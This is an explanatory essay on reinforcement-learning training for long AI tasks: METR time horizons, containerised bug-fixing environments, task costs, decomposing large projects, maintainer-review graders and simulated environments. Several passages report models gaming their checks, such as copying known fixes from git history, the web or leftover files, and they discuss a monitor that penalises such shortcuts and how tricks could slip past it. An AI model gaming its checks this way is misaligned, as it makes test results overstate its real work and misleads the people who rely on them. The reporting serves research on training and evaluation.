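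The proof assumes that each extra step adds its own skill and that the model doesn't forget earlier ones. In the experiment, training on the random mix made the model much worse than no training, which suggests that this comparison run went wrong and makes the curriculum look better than it should. Even the best model solved fewer than one in ten of the five-problem chains.

The model also improved on tasks it hadn't trained on. Its score rose from 0% to 3.5% on chains of six problems, from 0.8% to 3.2% on chains of seven, and from 0% to 2.2% on chains of eight. It also rose from 5.1% to 10.5% on the 2024 AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition, and from 22.9% to 47.1% on a set of logic problems. Ordinary training on single problems raised the AIME score only to 6.9% and lowered the logic score. Ord's prediction that RL will bring little improvement beyond the trained tasks doesn't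 fit these results well, although the geometry score fell slightly.

A curriculum mainly avoids wasting attempts on chains the model can't yet solve. It still requires long episodes, because the last stage uses full-length chains. In another experiment, Motwani and colleagues replaced some long examples with short ones and reached about the same accuracy, but the model had to process more tokens overall. This is worthwhile when long attempts are scarce or expensive. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that use tools, adjusting the permitted length of an attempt to the model's current ability.

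These results are weak evidence about multi-day work. The chains are long only in the number of dependent steps, and the model answers each chain in a single piece of text without running anything. The prompt also lists the steps in order, and each step has one correct answer, whereas a software engineer has to work out what the steps are and may not discover an early mistake for days.

### What METR's time horizons show

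If the multiplier had made long tasks impractical to learn, models should have stopped improving at them. Since 2025 the nonprofit METR has measured the length of task that models can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. AI models then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time the task takes humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve predicts success half the time. This horizon describes task difficulty in human hours, whereas Cotra's effective horizon describes how much experience a model needs for one piece of feedback.

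These horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, gives horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models' abilities at work related to AI research, which are also becoming harder to measure. It includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

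Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on METR's measurements as of October 2026, horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (with an interval of 104 to 158), which is about sevenfold growth a year. Companies' ability to train models also grew quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at Cotra's report, cites growth of about 10.7-fold a year in effective compute, which combines raw computing with improvements in algorithms. Cotra's approach had implied about 3.6-fold, mainly because it assumed much slower progress in algorithms.

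So even if the compute needed for training rose in proportion to task length, effective compute might have grown fast enough to keep up. The rapid growth of time horizons therefore doesn't refute the multiplier, but it doesn't confirm it either, because some of the progress in algorithms may consist of methods that reduce the need for long episodes, and companies used some of the extra compute for other purposes.

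The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried different ways of treating the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found little difference in difficulty between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily, so it increased much more between 30 minutes and 5 hours than between 3 minutes and 30.

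Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, so reward hacking inflates the longest horizons.

Time horizons can't show how long the training episodes were, and companies rarely publish that information. Models usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 12 hours needn't take a model 12 hours to practise. Training on whole 12-hour tasks could also produce a model with the same horizon as training on half-hour tasks, if the skills transferred well to longer work. One of the researchers behind METR's original measurements adds that any task a computer can grade could also serve as a training environment. Models may therefore have practised on tasks much like the ones in the test.

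We can learn more about feedback from the differences between kinds of work. The same researcher estimates that the horizon for using a computer through its screen is 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models see poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world, while the related model Opus 4.5 could do nearly five hours of software work. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models also lagged on tasks that call for judgement, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Length alone can't explain these gaps, because models can fail at short tasks of one kind while succeeding at much longer tasks of another.

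## Fixing a bug in a code repository

Coding and mathematics were the first subjects for large-scale RL on language models, because a program can check the results. Fixing a reported bug became a standard task. A person can usually fix a bug in minutes or hours rather than days, but longer software tasks use much of the same setup.

### How a repository becomes an environment

A repository stores a project's code and the history of its changes. On GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, users report bugs as "issues" and programmers propose fixes as "pull requests". Careful programmers add tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into exercises for models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, ran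 without errors and made at least one failing test pass. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

Companies now build training environments in much the same way, but automatically. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a system that separates each pull request into the fix and the tests, then returns the repository to its state before the fix. The system packs the code into a container, an isolated software package that also holds the libraries and tools the project needs. Without those, as *SWE-World* (2026) explains, a model could read and edit the files but usually couldn't run the project or its tests. Finally, the system checks that the grader's tests fail on the buggy code and pass with the real fix. If they don't, an AI agent tries to repair the grader.

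The container is the main difficulty because every project needs its own combination of software versions. *MEnvAgent* (2026) reports that finding the right versions for an old repository can take several hours. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the phone maker Xiaomi automated this work for eight programming languages and succeeded 70% of the time. That success rate was enough to train a model on more than 100,000 coding tasks.

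### One attempt, from start to score

Suppose a web framework crashes whenever a visitor uploads an empty file. The training system starts a fresh container and gives the model the text of the issue reporting the crash. In SWE-bench, the average issue has 195 words and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, so the model must first find the relevant code. Xiaomi's model has only three tools, which run a command, replace text in a file and mark the work as finished.

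The model searches for the upload code and writes a short script that reproduces the crash by uploading an empty file. It finds a function that assumes every file has a first line, adds a check for empty files and runs the script again. The crash is gone, but one of the project's existing tests now fails because the check also rejects files of unknown size. The model narrows the check, reruns the tests and marks the work as finished. The error messages from the crash and the failed test help the model correct its work during the attempt, but they don't affect its score.

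The grader then adds the tests from the original pull request, which the model hasn't seen, and runs them together with the older ones:

score = 1 if the failing tests now pass and the passing tests still pass; otherwise 0

In SWE-bench, a median of 51 tests per task check that existing features still work, so a repair that fixes uploads but breaks downloads scores 0. The model's fix can differ from the original programmer's, which averaged 33 lines, as long as it passes the tests. The system deletes the container, and the training algorithm compares the score with those of the other attempts at the same bug.

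### The robot checklist, applied to code

Resetting a robot's workspace takes time and often requires a person. To reset a repository, the system starts another container from the same saved image. It can make copies the same way, and Xiaomi's cluster runs more than 10,000 of these environments at once. If each attempt takes half an hour, 10,000 environments can complete 480,000 attempts a day, nearly as many as Google's 20 classroom robots made in four months.

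Running many attempts at once does cause problems. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained several models on repository tasks and tried to run up to 960 attempts at once. Some containers took an hour to start, and others never started. A limit on the team's account with the hosting company caused the failures, which stopped when the company raised it. Container images also take up a lot of storage, but *SWE-MiniSandbox* describes a way to isolate attempts without these images, using about 5% of the disk space and 25% of the preparation time.

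Resets are less clean when engineers pause slow attempts and finish them later, because training has updated the model by then and the new version has to continue from half-finished edits it might never have made. Chen and colleagues suspect this contributed to a low success rate in one of their runs.

Unlike a robot, which moves in real time, code runs as fast as the hardware allows. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the model spent most of each attempt generating text. One slow attempt took 7,500 seconds (just over two hours), and the GPUs that update the model spent between 30% and 74% of their time waiting. Faster text generation, or more GPUs for it, would have helped, but running the code in faster containers would have made little difference.

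Robots also have to work with incomplete and delayed sensor readings. A coding model can open any file, print any intermediate value and repeat a failed command exactly, while the training system records everything the model does. Even deleting the whole project only destroys a copy, although Chen and colleagues warn that odd behaviour, such as creating a million files, can exhaust a container's memory and crash it. Once someone has built the test suite, it scores every attempt without a person watching.

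Repository tasks therefore do well on all six questions. They also have an advantage over simulated robots, because the container runs the actual program, while a physics engine only approximates friction and contact. A fix that works in the container will usually work on a programmer's computer too, so the sim-to-real gap is close to zero for many bugs.

### Where the copy stops being exact

Many programs depend on outside services, such as a payment company or another firm's database, that engineers can't copy into the container. Engineers have to leave out tasks that need those services or build imitations of them. Good imitations are expensive. People told Barber and Denain that a convincing replica of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack could cost about $300,000, and one researcher complained that many website replicas are too buggy to be useful.

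Even small differences in installed software can matter. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's analysis for the coding company Cursor, describes a 2019 bug in a program called jq. The container included a version of jq newer than the fix, so the model couldn't reproduce the bug. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem and searched for the solution.

Some bugs appear only when thousands of people use a system at once, so a single container can't reproduce them. Engineers would need a network of machines and realistic traffic for every attempt at a fix, and if a bug takes six hours to appear, each attempt would take six hours too. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu expected tasks of this kind within a few years.

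Users are even harder to simulate. They change their minds, leave out details and notice problems that no test covers. A second model can play the user, but the feedback then depends on how well that model predicts what people want. A company also can't tell from test results whether the project's maintainers would accept the code.

Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, cause errors even when the container is otherwise perfect. A SWE-bench task has about 120 tests on average. If each one fails by chance once in a thousand runs, independently of the others, the grader rejects a correct fix

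1 − 0.999^120 ≈ 11% of the time

By Gupta and Joshi's formula, the model would then learn at about 89% of the normal speed. That is a tolerable loss, and engineers can reduce it by rerunning failed tests or removing unreliable ones.

Training an AI to fix most ordinary bugs is very different from training a physical robot. The two are more alike when the bug lies in how a program interacts with people, traffic or other companies' systems.

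### What an attempt costs

The $2,400 estimate of the computing needed per task comes from Erdil and colleagues, who published it in August 2025. For one training run, they calculate

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

Erdil and colleagues assume that a company uses each task five times across its research and production runs, which brings the total to $2,400. They use the price customers paid at the time for output from Grok 4. They argue that this is the true cost of the computing, because a company could sell the same capacity to customers. They used a forecast for the length of an attempt. Attempts at SWE-bench problems averaged about 20,000 tokens and attempts at newer training tasks about 100,000, and they expected another fivefold increase within a year.

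They work for Mechanize, which sells training tasks to AI companies, and conclude that these companies should pay more for each task. Others think attempts cost far less. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt (2025) guessed that a long attempt at a hard software task costs between 10 cents and $1.

| Estimate | Cost per attempt | Attempts counted | Total per task |
|---|---|---|---|
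| Erdil and colleagues | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| Greenblatt, high end | $1 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Greenblatt, low end | $0.10 | 100 | $10 |

A commenter on the post asked why the estimates differ so much, noting that attempts at hard software tasks often use millions of tokens. Greenblatt answered that companies also train on many smaller tasks that need fewer tokens, and that the price they charge customers can easily be three times what the computing costs them. He accepted that the gap narrows for the hardest tasks.

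Later training runs suggest that the two estimates describe different kinds of task. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the model made 16 attempts at each bug, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt. Even at $15 per million tokens, all 16 attempts together would cost at most about $15. At the same price, each of Alibaba's attempts to build a whole repository, which used about 700,000 tokens, would cost $10.50, more than Erdil and colleagues assumed.

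The success rate matters as much as the price of each attempt. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts. At 2%, it needs 50 attempts on average for each success, which costs $375 at $7.50 an attempt and $5 at 10 cents. If the model never solves a task, the company also can't tell whether the task is hard or impossible. One founder wanted proof that a person could solve such a task without seeing the answer.

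### Why good tasks are scarcer than attempts

If Greenblatt's low figure is right, buying even a $200 task costs 20 times as much as practising on it. If Erdil and colleagues are right, practising costs more than buying the task. But a company can buy more attempts by renting more machines, while good tasks require skilled people to design them and other skilled people to check their work. One founder told Barber and Denain that keeping up quality while producing more tasks was the main bottleneck in the industry, and another said it was what limited the company's revenue. Greenblatt expected spending on environments to stay at roughly a tenth of spending on RL computing, because companies already know how to buy computing on a huge scale and task building is hard to expand quickly.

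Tasks themselves are plentiful. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* offers more than 365,000 public ones, covering software, command-line work and web research. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) automatically built 45,320 repository environments for $891,000, or about $20 each. They then spent another $576,000 having models attempt the tasks and removing those that were impossible or too easy, which left about 9,000 environments. The total cost was therefore about $163 per usable environment, roughly eight times the original figure and a little below the $200–$2,000 range that Barber and Denain found for purchased tasks.

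Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the model solved 55% of the bugs on every attempt, so it learned nothing from more than half of its practice. An interviewee told Barber and Denain that a company might drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. A company training a coding model therefore has to replace tasks that have become too easy, much as a robotics team has to replace worn grippers.

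The grader is the hardest part to get right. Its tests can reject good work or accept bad work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a test that required the program to show a warning with exact wording. That wording came from a discussion among the programmers that the model couldn't see, and the issue didn't mention that a warning was needed. Fu and colleagues found a task in which the program was supposed to check a commit's full identifying code, but the test passed if it checked only the first seven characters.

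Engineers at Mechanize spend roughly a week on a typical task, according to the company's *What working at Mechanize is like*. They usually have an idea and a first grader fairly soon, then spend most of the effort making the grader fair, complete and consistent. They combine ordinary tests with a list of criteria for a grading model. In one failure the company describes, a model was told to push its work to the "main branch". It made its own copy of the repository and pushed to the main branch there. The grader checked only the original repository, so it gave a score of zero. To find mistakes like this, an engineer has to read many attempts by strong models, and those attempts can take a long time to run.

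AI can do part of the checking. Alibaba's Qwen team built an AI judge that explores each environment and checks whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. When given the real fix, the judge scored 91 out of 100 against human labels for clarity but only 81 for whether the tests matched, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Training on the tasks it approved improved results on two of three SWE-bench variants and made little difference on the third. The team also found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be badly made. Some tasks therefore look hard only because their grader is faulty, and running more attempts on them wastes money.

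### When the answer is still in the repository

A model can also earn a high score by finding the answer in its environment. The best-known example of this kind of reward hacking involves git. A repository downloaded today contains its whole history, including the commit that fixed the bug. If engineers only set the files back to an earlier version, the later commits remain in the container. A model can list every commit with one command, display the fix with another and copy it into the code. The tests pass because the copied code is the original fix. The model receives a score of 1, and training makes it more likely to search the history next time.

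Xiaomi's researchers saw this happen when they trained a 32-billion-weight model on containers that still held the later commits. They tracked it by counting commands that search the full history. They fixed this by deleting the later commits before training, and the makers of SWE-bench have done the same in their own containers.

Models then found other copies of the answer. In *Maco-RL* (November 2026), a model copied a missing function once from a folder of leftover build files and another time from a second copy of the source code. The researchers deleted these as well, and restored the original test files before grading to undo any changes the model had made.

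Stronger models can be better at finding known fixes. Jain examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, and found that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes, usually from the public web and sometimes from the repository's history. When Jain blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, lost less than one point. Opus 4.8's score fell by much less than its share of copied answers, so it could evidently have solved many of those bugs itself. These attempts were tests, but in training every copied answer would have earned full reward.

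Alibaba's Qwen team measured how often its model took shortcuts during training, and how often they worked, after removing future commits and cutting off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. The model still searched the commit history in 21% of its attempts, but this no longer helped, and those attempts succeeded slightly less often than average. It retrieved a finished solution from somewhere else in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those succeeded, compared with 60% of attempts overall.

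The team then added a monitor that reads the log of each attempt, including commands, network connections and edits, and lowers the reward when it finds a suspicious shortcut. The table gives average results on three variants of SWE-bench.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Solved with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
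| Total that passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor solves far fewer bugs honestly but scores almost eight percentage points higher on the tests, so a company that saw only the test results would have chosen the wrong model. That model's honest success rate also fell sharply late in training, even while its test results could stay high.

The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it appears, because the same monitor supplied both the penalties and the measurements. If the model learned a trick that the monitor misses, the table counts it as honest work. To reduce that risk, an AI reviewer examined a sample of attempts after each stage of training and added any new tricks to the monitor's list. Feedback stays fast because reading logs takes computing power rather than days of waiting, but the company has to keep updating the grader as long as the model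 keeps improving.

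## Building a whole program over several days

A model that fixes a bug usually gets its score within hours. Building a whole program can take a model days and a person months, so training would be much slower if every score had to wait for the finished product. But several of the largest projects that AI has completed had an existing program to show exactly what the new one should do, an advantage most software projects lack.

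### Projects with an exact reference

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark of 25 programs, a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. It can run the original with any input, read the documentation and look at sample tests. Its version must print exactly the same output as the original on every test.

One of the programs, gotree, is a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which at 40 hours a week would make the model roughly 6 to 49 times faster. A single run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the benchmark launched, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed on the most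 complex programs.

An exact reference makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out. A model could store the expected outputs in a table instead of writing a general program, so Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests. It also scores the code on a separate system without the original program, so the code can't call the original. When Epoch AI told models to cheat, none succeeded. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the models probably saw the source code of these programs in pre-training. Still, they rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that they had memorised.

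Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a larger project, completed in early 2026, in which 16 AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a compiler. A compiler translates human-written code into instructions a processor can execute. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code without internet access, for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents could also compare their work with GCC, a long-established compiler.

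Hobbyists rebuild the source code of commercial video games, and in 2026 AI agents began doing so too. They can check their work even more strictly by compiling the new code and comparing the result with the original game's machine code, byte by byte.

Mathematical proofs allow a similarly exact check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing out every step in a form a computer can verify.

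When companies move old software to a new language or framework, they can use the old version as a reference because it still runs. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 completed one such migration across 50 million lines of code in a day, compared with more than two months for a team working by hand. But a reference doesn't guarantee success. On Vals AI's *Code Migration*, which tests whether models can reproduce a program's behaviour in another language, the top model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 67.7%, at about $44 per test.

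### How to split a long project

Engineers who think long tasks can still give fast feedback usually argue that a long project is a collection of short ones. Carlini's compiler is a good example.

The initial specification required the compiler to build the Linux kernel, accept the same code as GCC, use no outside libraries and support several types of processor. Carlini then collected tests for individual language features, along with scripts that tried to compile well-known open-source programs. Each failing test became a small task with its own check.

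The agents worked on these tasks in parallel, each with its own copy of the code. An agent claimed a task by creating a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another. After finishing, an agent merged its changes with the other agents' work and deleted the file, and a new session started on the next task. Some agents had permanent roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

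Parts that work separately can still fail together, so the project also needed integration checks. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added a system that tested every change before accepting it. The full test suite was slow, so agents could run a random 1% or 10% of it. Each agent got the same sample every time, which let it notice when its own change had broken something. Because the samples differed between agents, together they covered much more of the suite.

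This arrangement failed when the agents reached the Linux kernel. The kernel either worked or didn't, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only a random selection. If the kernel failed, the fault was probably in that selection, and an agent could narrow it down by giving more of those files back to GCC. This let different agents look for different bugs. A few faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, and finding those took a further search through pairs of files.

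GCC therefore provided both correct answers and a working version of everything an agent wasn't testing at that moment, so a single pass-or-fail result gave information about individual files. An engineer can do much the same in training by removing one part of a finished program and asking a model to write the missing part. The rest of the program provides the starting state, and the program's tests provide the score.

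### The delays that splitting removes

Carlini was using a finished model rather than training one, but his project shows that two weeks of work can consist of sessions short enough for current training methods. The average session cost about $10 and, even if all 16 agents worked around the clock, lasted less than three hours, which is within the range of Alibaba's training episodes.

Training on undivided projects would be much harder. If a model were updated as often as Alibaba's largest model, a 14-hour attempt to rebuild gotree would finish about nine updates after it began, slightly more than the eight that Taylor described as tolerable. A 19-day attempt would finish about 290 updates after it began. A group of 16 attempts at gotree would also cost about $4,000 at customer prices.

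Suppose a program has 20 parts and a model needs two hours for each. One attempt at the whole program takes 40 hours. If the model attempts all the parts at the same time, the attempts still add up to 40 hours of running time, but the scores arrive after two hours.

Splitting also makes the scores more useful. If the model gets each part right 90% of the time, and the parts are independent, it gets the entire program right in only

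0.9^20 ≈ 12% of attempts

A single all-or-nothing score at the end would give most attempts a zero, even though most of their parts were correct, whereas separate scores show which parts are faulty. For example, the best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one on an obscure command for editing dates. Epoch AI counts a program as solved only when every test passes, so under that rule these versions would get the same training score as an empty file.

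### What splitting leaves out

Someone has to decide how to divide a program into parts, and testing each part does little to show whether that decision was good. For example, a program for managing a shop's stock might keep all its data in one file, with every feature working and every test passing. If the shop opens a second branch six months later and two people edit the file at once, the owner could discover that 30 features rely on there being only one user. The mistake would have happened on the first day, and no test of a single feature would have caught it.

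The compiler project ran into a smaller version of this problem within two weeks. Carlini tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining limitations, but new features and repairs often broke things that had worked before. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produced slower code than GCC does with its optimisations off. One component needed to start Linux on common PC processors had to fit within 32 kilobytes, but the agents' version exceeded 60 kilobytes, so their compiler called GCC for that step. Speed and size depend on choices made throughout a program, and an agent that works on one failing test at a time has little reason to reconsider those choices.

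Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI has automated the writing of code.

A program is also hard to split into separately tested parts when its requirements are vague. In one task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model must write a faster version of a software library. The instructions specify the exact version to match, the features to ignore and a speed-up of at least 5,000 times. A real user might only ask for the program to be faster. The model must then work out which operations are slow, how much complexity the user will accept and which behaviour has to stay the same. Nobody can write a test for each part until those questions are answered, and the user may not know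 the answers before trying the result.

Some faults appear only in real use. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, was preparing a benchmark from open-source code when one of its auditing agents found a security hole in a project's own solution. The project's maintainers had already approved that code. Users and attackers can expose such faults months later, long after a training episode normally ends.

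### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Feedback on code quality is delayed. Badly organised code can work perfectly on the day someone writes it and cause trouble later, when someone has to change it. Maintainers try to predict that trouble when they review a change, so their verdicts give an early estimate of it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these verdicts with test results. Four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score when it judged the models. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.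 Some were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem.

The models had only one try, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' approval was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the best model at each point in time.

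If all the human changes were good, the 68% figure means the maintainers wrongly rejected 32% of them. By Gupta and Joshi's formula, J could then be no higher than 0.68, even if the maintainers never approved bad work. Expert review would be fairly noisy as well as slow and expensive.

Cognition tried to turn maintainers' judgement into an automatic grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 experienced maintainers wrote tasks for projects they knew well and listed what they would require before accepting a solution.

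| What a maintainer wants to know | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Runs tests, which a model may first adapt to different function names |
| Do the new tests detect the problem? | Runs them on the old code, where they should fail |
| Does the change stay within its scope? | Limits which files and how many lines it may alter |
| Is the code clear and consistent with the project? | Asks a model to review it against written criteria |

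Some criteria are hard requirements, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets, with some counting more than others.

One task asked for a single function to handle every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the remaining lines directly to the screen's error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a programmer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. A maintainer had foreseen this problem, so the grader checks for it and fails the solution within minutes. Without that check, the problem might have taken months to appear.

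That speed requires a lot of work in advance. The first version had 150 tasks, and the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each. That adds up to over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. The maintainers tested the grader by trying to earn high scores with deliberately bad solutions, and by writing unusual but valid ones to make sure it didn't reject them.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the benchmark, with larger changes and 43% more hard requirements. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the user mentions only one place. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally accepted, partly because closer review found errors in the original. The stricter standard evidently reveals weaknesses that the previous version missed. Claude Opus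 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on this one, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at an average cost of $14.19 per task (Aleinikov, *Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). Because a solution that misses a hard requirement scores zero and no solution can score more than 100%, at least 49.1% of its attempts met all the hard requirements. At maximum effort, the cost rose to $44.70 and the score fell to 45.7%. This is one comparison on one benchmark, but it suggests that more computing during an attempt can't always make up for not knowing what a maintainer wants.

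Results on private code are similar. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests models on code licensed from companies, with tasks that include changing billing and tax calculations according to each company's own rules. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so this figure is a rough estimate, but the models couldn't have found the solutions online.

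These results are far better than we would expect if models had to wait months to see the consequences of their code before learning anything about its quality. There is still a large gap between making a program work and making a change that its maintainers would want to keep.

### Bringing later consequences into training

One way to make early decisions matter is to reveal a project in stages. The first request might be for a to-do list app. Later requests add support for several users and then offline use, and the model has to build each addition on the code it has already written. A careless design can earn full marks at the first stage and lose marks at the next two. If the final score is the average across all stages, training rewards designs that are easy to extend.

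Real projects can supply such sequences. Lu and colleagues say that maintainers chose some FrontierCode tasks from chains of related pull requests, and the later requests in a chain can show what the first change should have allowed for. Other benchmark builders make the initial task larger. ZenML, a software company, describes a benchmark, SWE Marathon, whose tasks include building complete web applications and compilers, with several layers of checks on the result.

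Running the stages in order brings back some of the delay that splitting the task removed. Five two-hour stages take ten hours because each depends on the one before. An engineer can cut this to four hours by making four copies of the program's first version and having a model attempt a different extension in each copy at the same time. But the extensions no longer build on one another, so this arrangement misses problems that accumulate gradually.

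A critic can offer feedback before an attempt is over by predicting the final score from the unfinished work. Training can then give each step credit for how much it changed the prediction:

credit for a step = prediction after the step − prediction before it

Suppose the critic predicts a score of 0.50 at the start of a project. After the model chooses a database, the prediction falls to 0.35, so that choice immediately receives a credit of −0.15, perhaps days before the program is complete. Writing a good set of tests then raises the prediction to 0.40 and receives a credit of +0.05. If the finished program scores 1, the remaining work receives +0.60.

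The three credits add up to 0.50, which is the real score minus the critic's first prediction. The critic's later predictions don't change this total if the attempt runs to the end. A poor critic can give low credit to the wrong step, as it may have done with the database, but the total still depends on the real score. If training stops the attempt early to save time, the total depends on the critic's last prediction instead, and the model may learn to produce work that only looks promising.

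The critic also has to learn from somewhere. It needs finished attempts to compare its predictions with, although it may not need many. If a company stopped 95% of its attempts after 2 hours and let the other 5% run for the full 40, the average length would be

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9 hours

That is about a tenth of the time needed to finish them all. The critic would then learn from a small number of long attempts, many of them by earlier versions of the model, and its predictions could be least reliable when the model tried something new. It also couldn't learn about consequences that appear after the longest attempts end. If those attempts last 40 hours, the critic might learn which designs cause trouble on the second day, but not which ones cause trouble after six months.

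## Using a model in place of running or checking the work

A critic that scores unfinished work still needs some attempts to run to the end. A company can also replace the slow part entirely with a second model. That model can predict what the environment would return, so no code has to run, or grade the finished work without tests.

### Predicting what the environment would return

A language model trained on many records of actions and their results can often predict the next result. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build DreamGym, a training system developed mostly at Meta. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to imitate three environments: an online shop (WebShop), a household where the agent does chores (ALFWorld) and a set of realistic websites (WebArena).

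During RL, the agent chooses an action, such as clicking a button. The simulator model receives that action along with the task, the history of the attempt and a few similar steps from its records. It reasons about the likely effect and writes a short description of the next page, without the underlying code. At the end of the attempt, it classifies the result as a success or failure. It also generates variations on tasks that the agent solves about half the time, because the agent learns the most from those.

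The table gives success rates for one of the agents, which also had 8 billion weights.

| Where the agent practised | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Simulator only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Simulator, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Simulated practice followed by 5,000 real steps worked better than 80,000 real steps alone, much as simulated grasping greatly reduced the number of real grasps Google's robots needed. On WebArena, simulated training also took between a fifth and a third of the time. But the agent still failed at about nine in ten WebArena tasks, and real practice was a weak baseline there because the websites are hard to reset. The zero in the second row also slightly understates the use of real data, since the simulator had learned from recorded real steps.

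*SWE-World* applies the same idea to fixing bugs, but uses models only for the resource-intensive steps. The agent opens and edits real files. When it runs code, a model predicts the output, including any error messages. At the end, another model takes the proposed fix and the tests, predicts the test report and gives a pass or a fail. Both models are given the correct fix, which the agent can't see, so the method works only for bugs that someone has already fixed. But it can use projects whose containers are too difficult to build. Its developers collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories this way.

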